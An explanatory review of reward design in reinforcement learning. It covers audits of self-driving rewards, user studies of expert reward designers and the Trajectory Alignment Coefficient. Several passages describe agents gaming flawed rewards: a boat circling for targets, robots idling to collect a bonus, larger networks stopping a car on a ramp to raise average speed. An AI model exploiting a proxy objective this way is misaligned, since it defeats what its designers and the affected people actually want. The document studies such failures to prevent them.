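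Eight of the closely studied papers used reward shaping, and none of them stated which reward terms were shaping and which were objectives. Most of the eight also judged their trained policies by measures other than the return. If a policy crashed often, readers could not tell whether the learner had failed to maximise the reward or had maximised a reward that tolerated crashes.

### A crash that scores better than staying parked

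To check the order of preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They assumed that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car, and calculated each run's return from the reward formula, without any training.

Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 for moving fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 1. Damage that destroys the car therefore subtracts as much reward as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds. On a 1 km route, a car that accelerates to 60 km/h, drives 500 metres and then crashes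 in the opposite lane gets about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while the parked car gets 0.

A larger penalty does not help if ordinary driving earns reward fast enough. Another of the seven rewards subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle but adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h the car earns 600 per second, so the penalty cancels a sixth of a second of driving. In some form, all seven rewards add reward for ordinary driving at every step but give a crash only a single penalty that is too small, or no penalty.

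Some details make these failures less damning. All seven rewards still give a completed drive a higher return than a crash, because a crash ends the run and the car loses the reward for the rest of the route. Training on them should reduce crashes that the car can avoid without losing progress. The rewards go wrong when driving safely means making less progress, as when the safest choice is to stop and wait. One of the seven also comes from a racing video game, where Knox and colleagues accept that ordinary safety standards do not apply. In another task, the car could not drive slower than 40 km/h, so the learner could not choose to stay put.

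### How much collision risk a reward allows

The two rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash could still favor driving when a crash is too likely. To measure this, Knox and colleagues added a third run, in which the car reaches its destination, and calculated how likely success must be for driving to have the same expected return as staying parked.

One of the two rewards, by Isele and colleagues, was for a car crossing a road junction. It has three terms: −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. The returns, without discounting, are then:

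| Run | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 10 steps × −0.01, then −10 | −10.1 |
| Stay put | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1 |
| Cross successfully | 20 steps × −0.01, then +1 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability of success, driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Under this reward, driving beats staying put as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its attempts, or about one in six.

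Knox and colleagues converted the break-even crash rate of 16.5% into a distance per collision to compare it with human driving. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 crossings (0.835/0.165) for every crash, and it covers half a crossing before it crashes. With a crossing of about 0.02 km, the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision. A policy that crashed every 120 metres would therefore score better than one that did not drive.

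The most cautious of the nine rewards breaks even at about 1 km per collision. That is about 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. The estimate uses collisions reported to the police, which leaves out minor bumps, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The break-even crash rate depends on details that look unrelated to safety. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at junctions where the car's view was blocked. If everything else stays the same, including the reward weights, the total penalty for staying put rises from 1 to 3 and the break-even crash rate rises from 16.5% to about 35%. Applying the training discount factor of 0.99 has a smaller effect, lowering the original 16.5% to roughly 13%.

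Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step length and conditions for ending a run, so readers of the other nine could not do this calculation from the papers alone.

A designer can use the same method outside driving. For example, the scheduler earns 0.1 at every step and loses 50 whenever a server crashes. Suppose a riskier setting would double the steady reward to 0.2. The extra 0.1 per step offsets one crash every 500 steps, so the riskier setting earns more than a crash-free one if crashes are rarer than that. An operator who has no opinion about whether the penalty should be 50 will probably still know whether a crash every 500 steps is acceptable.

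### The case for mild penalties

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. The penalty in the junction reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to hold policies to one collision per 2,000 km, which is about the collision rate of drunk teenage drivers. Any policy that crashed more than once in 100,000 crossings would then score worse than one that never moved. A new learner crashes far more often than that, so it would learn to stay still and never get the practice it needs.

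Knox and colleagues reply that the definition of good driving should not depend on how well the learner currently drives. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small collision penalty that is raised to its true value as the policy improves. Since the penalty is only temporarily lower, the final reward still ranks policies correctly.

The principle is sound, but they did not test either remedy and list such a test as future work. A penalty of 180,000 next to a reward of 1 could also make training unstable. The check shows convincingly that these rewards do not describe safe driving, but the audit does not establish whether a learner could succeed with a reward that does.

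### Missing and overlapping terms

To look for missing terms, Knox and colleagues listed eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. All ten rewards lacked at least one of these. Time, collisions and progress were the most common terms. A reward with only those three doesn't penalize harsh braking and acceleration, even when they are unpleasant for passengers.

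Knox and colleagues call this exercise highly subjective, because they wrote the list themselves and a term can partly cover an attribute it does not name. For instance, a penalty on acceleration saves some fuel and makes the ride somewhat smoother. The list is also demanding, which partly explains the ten failures out of ten. A researcher who studies junction crossings may reasonably leave out vehicle wear.

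Redundant reward terms can count the same outcome twice. If a self-driving car's reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. Deleting either term would leave some harms or costs uncounted, because collisions also hurt people and repair costs also cover ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because repair costs already cover it.

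### When trial and error is reasonable

Knox and colleagues found no drastic loopholes in the driving papers, such as a car that circles forever to collect reward for progress. They suspect that trial and error explains this, because a designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward before publishing. They identified only one loophole, a subtle one in which a racing car was rewarded for staying near the centre of the track and so missed the fastest line.

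Trial and error may therefore remove only the faults that are easy to see in a trained policy. Watching a few hours of simulated driving can't show that a reward would tolerate a crash every 110 metres, especially if the policy drives better than that. A few minutes of arithmetic would show it, but only two of the 24 survey respondents reported scoring example runs.

Knox and colleagues object to changing a task's definition because a particular learner struggles with it. They accept trial and error in two cases. In the first, the designer has defined the true reward separately and is tuning shaping terms. In the second, the designer learns something new about what they want by seeing the trained behaviour, and changes the reward only to reflect that.

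Under this distinction, the seven survey respondents who closed a loophole were probably correcting a reward that did not capture what they wanted, which is the second case. The 13 who changed the reward to get past a plateau were adapting it to the learner. That is reasonable if they kept the true objectives separate from the additions, but Booth and colleagues did not ask whether they did, and none of the eight driving papers that used shaping explicitly distinguished the two.

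With competing objectives, the two cases are hard to tell apart. Suppose the data-centre operator sees that the trained scheduler makes one user wait far too long, and raises the weight on fairness. The operator may have discovered that fairness matters more than they thought. Or the old weight may have been right, and the learner may have needed more training to find a policy that served everyone. The operator changes the reward in the same way in both cases, and a better result afterwards does not show which explanation was correct.

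## How experts design rewards under observation

Surveys and published papers leave out most of what happens between the first version of a reward and the last, so Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, the grid game in which a program has to drink before it can eat and scores one point for each step it isn't hungry.

The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. To count as experts, they needed to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in their research, or passed a course that covered it in depth, so some may have known the subject only from a course.

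### One hour with a notebook

Each participant received $40 and had an hour to work in an interactive notebook. They chose the four numbers of the reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, then trained an agent and looked at the result. The notebook plotted the task metric, the return from the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants had to train at least three agents, though they could train the same one three times. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes, and submitted their best combination five minutes before the end. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus.

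The first 12 participants worked with a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so Booth and colleagues switched to a 4 × 4 grid for the other 18.

Participants didn't need to invent a reward, because every available algorithm could learn from the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. Even so, 97% of them shaped their reward. All but two tried more than one, and the average was 4.1 different rewards in the hour. About half named a specific fault at least once before changing the numbers. One participant, for example, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also punished the agent for walking back to the water. Others guessed, such as P28, who set the best and worst situations to 1 and −1 and gave another "some arbitrary small value".

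### Testing whether a reward is valid

An agent can fail because it has not learned what the reward favours, or because the reward favours the wrong thing. An invalid reward function has the second problem: its best policy does not perform the intended task. Booth and colleagues tested for this with value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the game, so that slow or unlucky learning cannot affect the answer. The test had five steps:

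1. Place the food and water in one of the 12 possible layouts.
2. Compute the best policy for the task metric, with a discount factor of 0.99.
3. Compute the best policy for the participant's reward, with the discount factor that the participant chose.
4. Play 100 games with each policy, using the same random seed.
5. Call the reward valid in that layout if both policies average the same number of steps without hunger.

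Distance matters because the agent may become thirsty on the way to the food, and the results got much worse as the distance grew:

| Grid | Steps between food and water | Valid in the closest layouts | Valid in the farthest layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 5 to 16 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 3 to 9 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) therefore submitted a reward that fails in at least some layouts, and 11 of those rewards work when the food and water are close. The notebook picked a layout at random for each agent. Four of the 12 layouts put the food and water in opposite corners, so a participant who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one of those four. A designer who judges a reward by watching agents can easily miss a fault that appears only in some layouts.

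The 53% is a rough estimate because there were only 30 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid rewards runs from about 30% to 64%. The test also counts any shortfall as a failure, whether the policy is slightly wasteful or never eats. It uses each participant's own discount factor, so some failures may come from that choice and not from the four numbers.

### Overfitting in the submitted rewards

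Booth and colleagues also checked for reward overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the closest layouts. They trained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings, ten times each. They called a submitted reward overfit if another of the participant's rewards beat it by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 games (four steps per game) under at least one algorithm. Fifteen of the 22 submitted rewards (68%) were overfit by this definition.

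Participant P20 is the clearest case of an expert submitting a reward function that performed worse than one they had already tried. P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN averaged 138,092 steps without hunger, or about 28 per game. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which DDQN averaged 1,031 such steps, or about one in every five games.

The 68% figure for overfitting is probably too high. A participant with four rewards faced nine comparisons, and losing any one of them counted as overfitting. Ten-run averages are also noisy, as the large drop in DDQN's score on retesting showed, so a gap of 20,000 can easily arise by chance. The test leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant used, so it cannot show that the submitted reward did better with them, and some participants may just have picked the worse of their own rewards.

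An appendix uses a stricter measure that compares averages across all three algorithms, and finds that 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted. The appendix leaves out six people whose rewards were invalid even in the closest layouts, one more than the main text implies.

### Rating situations instead of adding up rewards

Most participants (83%) built a reward by asking how good each situation is. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over a game or that the time the agent spends in each situation matters. Booth and colleagues got these figures by breaking the session notes into 990 short summaries and grouping them into themes.

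Participant P25 assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. P25 thought it was better to be hungry than thirsty, so they assigned 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

This is a sensible rating of the four situations, since the agent can't eat until it has drunk. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards over 200 steps. If it stands at the water and drinks at every step, it is always hungry and never thirsty, so it collects 200 × 0.3 = 60 without eating.

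To check whether fetching food would earn more, subtract 0.3 from all four numbers, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if discounting is ignored. The reward becomes [−1.3, 0, −0.65, 0.7]. Staying at the water now earns exactly 0, and a trip is worth making only if its total is positive. When the food is nine steps away, a trip has three stages:

1. **Walking to the food.** The agent is hungry but not thirsty, so these nine steps earn 0. Thirst returns with 10% probability at each step, so the agent arrives in time on only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of trips.
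2. **Eating.** The agent eats for ten steps on average before thirst returns. Nine of those steps leave it with neither need and earn 9 × 0.7 = 6.3. The tenth leaves it fed but thirsty and costs 0.65, for a total of 5.65.
3. **Walking back.** The agent is hungry and thirsty for nine steps, which costs 9 × 1.3 = 11.7.

A trip that reaches the food in time therefore loses about 6 on average. If the agent becomes thirsty on the way there, it has to turn back without eating, and nothing offsets the loss. Even if the agent leaves the food before it becomes thirsty again, the trip loses about 4.5. The best policy under P25's reward is to drink forever, which scores zero on the task metric.

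P25 could have kept the situations in the same order and changed only the gaps between their ratings, which were the wrong size for the time the agent would spend in each situation. With the other three numbers unchanged, lowering "hungry only" from 0.3 to −0.33 would make trips worthwhile on average, even at nine steps, and "hungry only" would still rank above "thirsty only" at −0.35.

The same arithmetic shows why a reward can work in one layout and fail in another. Participant P23's reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. The table gives the average gain from a trip compared with staying at the water, including trips on which the agent has to turn back:

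| Reward | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1] | +7.3 | +3.9 |
| P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | +1.6 | −2.0 |
| P25, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | +0.2 | −6.6 |

This agrees with the value-iteration test, in which P23's reward was valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners and invalid when they were in opposite corners. P25's reward gives almost a tie at three steps, and the model is too rough to be relied on for a difference that small.

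P23 was one of the few who considered how reward accumulates. P23 said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But P23 did not work out the totals, and P23's reward gives 0.5 for exactly that situation.

Booth and colleagues consider this neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards. It can't be the whole explanation, because at least nine of the 25 participants who rated situations still submitted a valid reward. They cite a 2015 finding by Knox and Stone that non-experts who train an agent by giving it feedback also judge the immediate action and ignore how rewards add up. The driving rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car have a similar fault, because small rewards at every step outweigh one penalty.

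### Two needs but only one objective

Hungry Thirsty has two interacting needs but no real trade-off between objectives. Participants could also have copied a correct reward from the instructions, which an operator balancing latency against power cannot do. The study therefore shows mistakes that designers make before they reach the harder question of how much of one objective to give up for another.

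Designers can make the same mistakes with weighted sums, which accumulate in the same way. Suppose a designer gives a scheduler a large reward for finishing a job and a small bonus for each step with low power use. The bonus may look minor by comparison, but the scheduler can collect it at every step by leaving servers off.

The exact rates are less likely to carry over to professionals. The participants had an hour to work on an unfamiliar task, and nearly a quarter of them were undergraduates. A professional with weeks to spend might catch an error like P25's. But the participants also had advantages many professionals lack, including a reward of only four numbers, training runs that took minutes, and a live plot of the true task metric.

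### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

P25 could have found the problem by comparing the total for a game spent drinking with the total for a game with some eating in it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced a measure that automates this kind of comparison, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a recorded run. A person ranks a set of runs from best to worst, and a computer ranks the same runs by their return under the proposed reward and discount factor. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

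TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

- P is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward.
- Y is the number of pairs that tie only in the person's ranking.

This is Kendall's tau with an adjustment for ties, so it again runs from −1 to 1. It requires no training, and a designer who changes a weight can see the new score at once.

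The researchers illustrate it with a driving task, in which one of the options is a gamble:

| Option | Return | Rank under the reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive, with a 10% chance of crashing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree only on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Because every pair counts equally, the coefficient would still be 0.67 if the one mistake had been trivial.

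If the designer raises the crash penalty from 50 to 91, the gamble's average return falls just below 0 and the coefficient rises to 1. The reward is still dangerous, because driving with a 9% chance of crashing has an average return of 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 91 = 0.91, which beats staying parked. The coefficient does not reflect this because it covers only the options the person ranked, and this was not one of them.

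With competing objectives, the coefficient can also show that no weights reproduce the operator's ranking. For example, three policies might score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two objectives, and the operator might rank the compromise first and the other two equal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the returns are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. They match the operator's ranking on one pair and contradict it on another, and the operator ties the third, so the coefficient is 0. No other weights do better, and equal weights give −1. A designer who can't get above 0 has a reason to change the form of the reward instead of trying more weights. On a real problem, though, a low score may only mean that the designer has not yet found the right weights.

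### What the score leaves out

Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the coefficient when all runs have the same length. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves this for endless runs and presents it as a strength, because the original and modified rewards rank all policies in the same order. It proves the same for potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, if the runs being compared start from the same distribution of situations.

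However, the coefficient cannot predict whether an agent will learn. Without discounting, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1], which differ only in scale and offset, both score a perfect 1. Yet Q-learning did far worse with the second at a discount factor of 0.99.

The researchers recommend using different kinds of runs, which they produced by stopping the training of several agents early. For 54 Hungry Thirsty rewards, they compared coefficients calculated from small samples of runs with those calculated from 1,200 runs. The average correlation was 0.83 with 12 runs and 0.93 with 25. They settled on 12 because people can't rank hundreds of runs.

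But all these runs came from a single layout, with the food and water in adjacent corners. P23's reward fails only when the food and water are far apart, so P23 could not have discovered the problem from a high score in this layout. Similarly, an operator who ranks runs from a quiet night would learn little about how well a scheduler's reward works at the busiest hour.

### Choosing between two rewards

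To test whether the coefficient helps people, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recruited 11 practitioners, all of whom had done research on reinforcement learning. They worked with the 4 × 4 version of Hungry Thirsty. Each participant first studied a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs, with video clips, and then repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards. Every participant worked under three conditions, making four choices in each:

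| Information shown | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Rewards, coefficient and a chart of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

A reward counted as better if agents trained on it spent more steps without hunger, both during training and at the end, on average across three algorithms and many settings. The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The reported times also exclude the time spent ranking the runs.

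Without the coefficient, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance, even though 11 of the 12 choices were between a reward that worked and one that did not. In those 11 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per game, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. All the failed rewards in those pairs give a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, and none of the better rewards do. A participant who always picked the reward with the lower number for that situation would have been right all 12 times.

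One of the failed rewards, [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], is valid by the trip arithmetic, which favours fetching food at both three and nine steps. Agents probably found the steady reward at the water first and seldom explored far enough to find anything better. Rewarding an agent for a situation it can stay in forever can therefore spoil learning even when the policy that earns the most reward is the intended one.

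This study tested the coefficient under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers derived the "expert" ranking from the task metric rather than from a human expert, and later used the same metric to judge which reward was better. A real expert would make mistakes and might be inconsistent. Three participants also chose correctly every time without the coefficient, so some people did not need it.

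### Tuning eight weights

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), participants had to set the reward weights themselves instead of being given ready-made rewards. The study used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight terms: progress towards the pad, changes in speed, changes in tilt, leg contact with the ground, use of the main engine, use of the side engines, crashing and landing safely. The standard weights differ greatly in size, so equal weights do not work. Some terms also conflict, since the engines that slow the craft use fuel.

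One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye. The 11 participants, all practitioners with a master's degree or a doctorate, saw 15 of those pairs. They then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied, without training any agents. Five participants saw the returns of both runs in every pair, recalculated after each change. The other six also saw the coefficient.

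Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward and recorded 125 landings per reward. A landing counted as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average success rate | 20% | 63% |
| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |
| Average number of weight changes | 50 | 44 |

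The difference in success was statistically significant by a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. With five participants, an average of 20% and a standard error of 20 points are possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant had succeeded as often, the group's average would have doubled. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small addition, since participants without the coefficient could already see which pairs their reward got wrong and only had to count them.

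The coefficient reduced the reported workload by 30%, which was also significant. Participants who had it still changed the weights 44 times on average, so tuning was not quick. Their rewards also performed well below the standard Lunar Lander reward, which led to a successful landing every time. When Muslimani and colleagues used a computer to fit the weights to the expert's 148 judgements, the success rate was 70%, not significantly different from the 63% that people reached with the coefficient.

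Lunar Lander comes closer than Hungry Thirsty to a reward with competing objectives, but the study scored only one of them. The expert cared most about landing on the pad, and the success rate does not measure fuel, speed or smoothness. Two participants could have weighed a gentle descent against saving fuel very differently and received the same score.

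## What badly balanced rewards do to behaviour

When a reward combines several objectives, failures can be hard to notice because the policy's return may still look good. The policy may neglect one objective, do nothing at all, collect a reward that was only meant to help it learn, or serve most users well and a few terribly. These failures have different causes, so a designer who raises a weight without first identifying the cause may make things worse.

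### One objective crowds out another

In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the same system with three different rewards, which makes the effect of the reward unusually clear. In their simulation, three Wi-Fi access points share a channel, and each serves two devices. Each access point has its own policy, which chooses a device and a transmission power. The second access point suffers the most interference from the others. Throughput is the share of time slots with a successful transmission, added up over the access points, so it can exceed 1 when several transmit at once.

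| Reward | Total throughput (approximate) | Second access point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successful transmissions | 1.8 | Starved |
| Each success earns log(1/u), where u is that access point's recent throughput | 1.6 | Starved |
| The same, plus an individual penalty for high power when transmissions fail | 1.5 | Slightly below the other two |

The second reward was meant to promote fairness. A successful transmission adds 2.3 to the reward if the access point's recent throughput is 0.1, but only 0.22 if it is 0.8. All three access points receive the sum of these rewards. Yu and colleagues explain that this sum stays positive even if the weakest access point never transmits, so the policies have little incentive to explore better alternatives and settle close to maximum throughput.

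The formula supports this explanation, which attributes the problem to learning. If the two strong access points each succeed in 80% of slots and the weak one never does, the average reward is 2 × 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.36 per slot. If all three succeed in half the slots, it is 3 × 0.5 × 0.693 = 1.04. The reward for sharing is therefore almost three times as high, but the policies did not learn to share. The first reward has the opposite problem, since it is higher when the second access point is starved (1.8 against 1.5).

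The individual penalty works because an access point can no longer transmit at full power without risking a penalty. If the second access point's transmission fails while the first is transmitting at full power, the first loses 1 and the second loses nothing. But throughput was a sixth lower than with the first reward. Yu and colleagues tested the three rewards in only one layout.

A bonus can also crowd out an objective by diluting its weight. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) analyses rewards for sending computing tasks to nearby servers or to the cloud, where some classes of task have more important deadlines than others. Suppose the reward pays β for a task finished on time and subtracts w for a missed deadline. If a class misses a fraction v of its deadlines, its average reward per task is

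β(1 − v) − w·v = β − (w + β)·v

A late task incurs the penalty w and also loses the punctuality bonus β, so the effective penalty is w + β. With penalties of 9 for urgent tasks and 1 for routine ones, urgent deadlines count nine times as much. If the designer adds a bonus of 10 for every punctual task, the effective penalties become 19 and 11, and urgent deadlines count less than twice as much, even though the bonus is the same for every task. In the paper's tests, the best policy under a reward shifted in this way had a cost up to 10.4% above the optimum.

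### Doing nothing

If penalties outweigh gains, the highest-scoring policy may be to avoid the task. Suppose the data-centre scheduler can reject requests. It gets 1 for each request it finishes in time, loses 20 for each late one and gets 0 for a rejection. Accepting requests scores better than rejecting them only if fewer than 1 in 21 are late. A trained scheduler that is late 2% of the time would average 0.58 per request, so the reward is sensible. But a new one that is late 30% of the time loses an average of 5.3 per request. It can stop the losses immediately by rejecting everything, and then it gets no more practice. A realistic crash penalty could keep a self-driving car parked for the same reason.

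When a run can end early, an agent can avoid penalties by ending it rather than by doing nothing. A walking robot whose penalties exceed its gains at every step scores best by falling over at once. *Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023), which trains a legged robot on a weighted sum of nine terms, guards against this by never letting the total for a step go below zero. The paper warns that this requires more careful tuning at the start. This is probably because every step on which penalties exceed gains now scores zero, so the robot can't learn which of those steps were worse.

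Measured cases of idling are harder to find than precautions against it. The nearest thing to a controlled test is an experiment in which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the weight between task success and safety, as part of their 2020 study of real-world obstacles. They used four simulated bodies: a cart that has to swing up a pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The reward at each step was

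(1 − α) × task reward + α × number of safety limits satisfied

They trained two algorithms with different values of α, using five random seeds and 30,000 episodes per run, and plotted the task reward and the violations of each limit separately. As α rose, the policies quickly began to stay within the limits, but raising it too far quickly ruined their performance on the task. They report the results only as curves, without numerical values, so the exact width of the useful range of α is unclear.

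The safety term helps to explain the collapse. The cart must stay within its track, keep its acceleration low, and not let the pole move too fast when it is nearly upright. A cart that stands still with the pole hanging down meets all three limits at every step. Swinging the pole up increases the total reward only if the gain in task reward, times 1 − α, exceeds the extra violations, times α. A gain of 1 per step can offset one extra violation per step at α = 0.5, but only one every nine steps at α = 0.9.

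The effect of a given α also depends on the body. The cart has three limits and the humanoid has five, so the safety term has a wider range for the humanoid. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call their mixture naive and use it to illustrate the conflict, not to recommend a way to make robots safe.

### Collecting a side reward

The best-known case of a policy that skips the task is a boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players of the game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress. The trained policy circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the policy scored 20% more on average than human players.

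A bonus for finishing would not necessarily have fixed this. If circling earns c points per second and T seconds remain, the bonus has to exceed c × T minus the points the boat would collect on its way to the finish. A bonus large enough for a two-minute race may therefore be too small for a ten-minute one. Limiting the number of times each target gives points would be more reliable, because it would cap the points the boat could earn by circling.

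The boat race dates from an era of simpler systems, but designers still make the same mistake. *Sight Over Site* (2025) trained a robot to find a position from which it could inspect an object. One term in the reward was for facing the target, and the robot learned to stand still and collect it. A penalty for staying in a small area for more than three consecutive steps got the robot moving again. Like the scheduler that rejects every request, the robot had learned to do nothing, but weaker penalties would help only the scheduler, because the robot stood still to collect a reward rather than to avoid a penalty.

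In *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026), an agent moves a box over an image until the box fits an object, then has to decide to stop. The reward for stopping was 10 times the overlap between box and object, typically no more than 6. According to the paper, the rewards accumulated over the maximum of 15 steps far exceeded that bonus, so continuing to the end always gave a higher total. The agent no longer chose to stop, and training collapsed by epoch 26. The cause was a term that penalised departures from constant velocity, although an agent closing in on an object has to slow down. The researchers replaced it with a penalty on abrupt changes of direction, and the average probability of stopping rose from 0.50 to 0.69 over 70 epochs.

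Seven of the 24 designers in the survey by Booth and colleagues had changed a reward to close a loophole.

### Good averages and badly served users

A reward based on an average can be high while some users get very little. If 90% of requests take 20 ms and the other 10% take 220 ms, average latency is 40 ms, the same as if every request took 40 ms. If the slow requests all come from one user, that user waits eleven times as long as everyone else, and the latency term does not change.

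An equal penalty for every missed deadline has the same weakness. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* proves that the best policy for such a reward minimises the overall rate of missed deadlines plus a penalty for using the cloud, regardless of the operator's priorities. If 5% of tasks are urgent, missing every urgent deadline incurs the same total penalty as missing about one in 19 routine deadlines. The paper finds this flaw in an earlier system's reward, even though the system's stated objective weighted tasks by priority.

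Averages over time can mislead too. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues plotted safety violations within an episode, the cart's violations clustered in the period when it was swinging back and forth. They suggest that designers also look at conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the requests above, the worst 10% average 220 ms, so this measure reveals the slow user. It would still miss a user who sends only one request in a thousand, so separate figures for each group remain useful.

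### Stronger learners and wrong rewards

A flawed reward may do little harm while the learner is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the main early experiment on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each task, they wrote a true reward and trained policies on a proxy, a deliberately flawed substitute. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and measured both rewards.

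Their four environments were road traffic with some self-driving cars, a simulated COVID epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The nine proxies had three kinds of fault:

| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
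| Wrong measure of the objective | Average speed in place of average commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp for good. Suppose merging slows 19 other cars from 30 to 25 metres per second. The average speed of all 20 cars is 25 if the car merges and 28.5 if it never moves. Stopping therefore raises the proxy, but it makes average commute time much worse because the stopped car never arrives.

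Pan and colleagues call such abrupt changes phase transitions. Beyond some network size, the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. This was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. In the epidemic simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions before infections became visible. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the true reward also included a penalty for the political damage caused by restrictions that the public would see no reason for.

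More capable policies did not always do worse. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored higher on both rewards. Some policies, though, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting.

Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends heavily on the definition of the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the patient's expected costs, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, about 4,200 units of insulin cost as much as one visit. Many patients and doctors would prefer the safer treatment.

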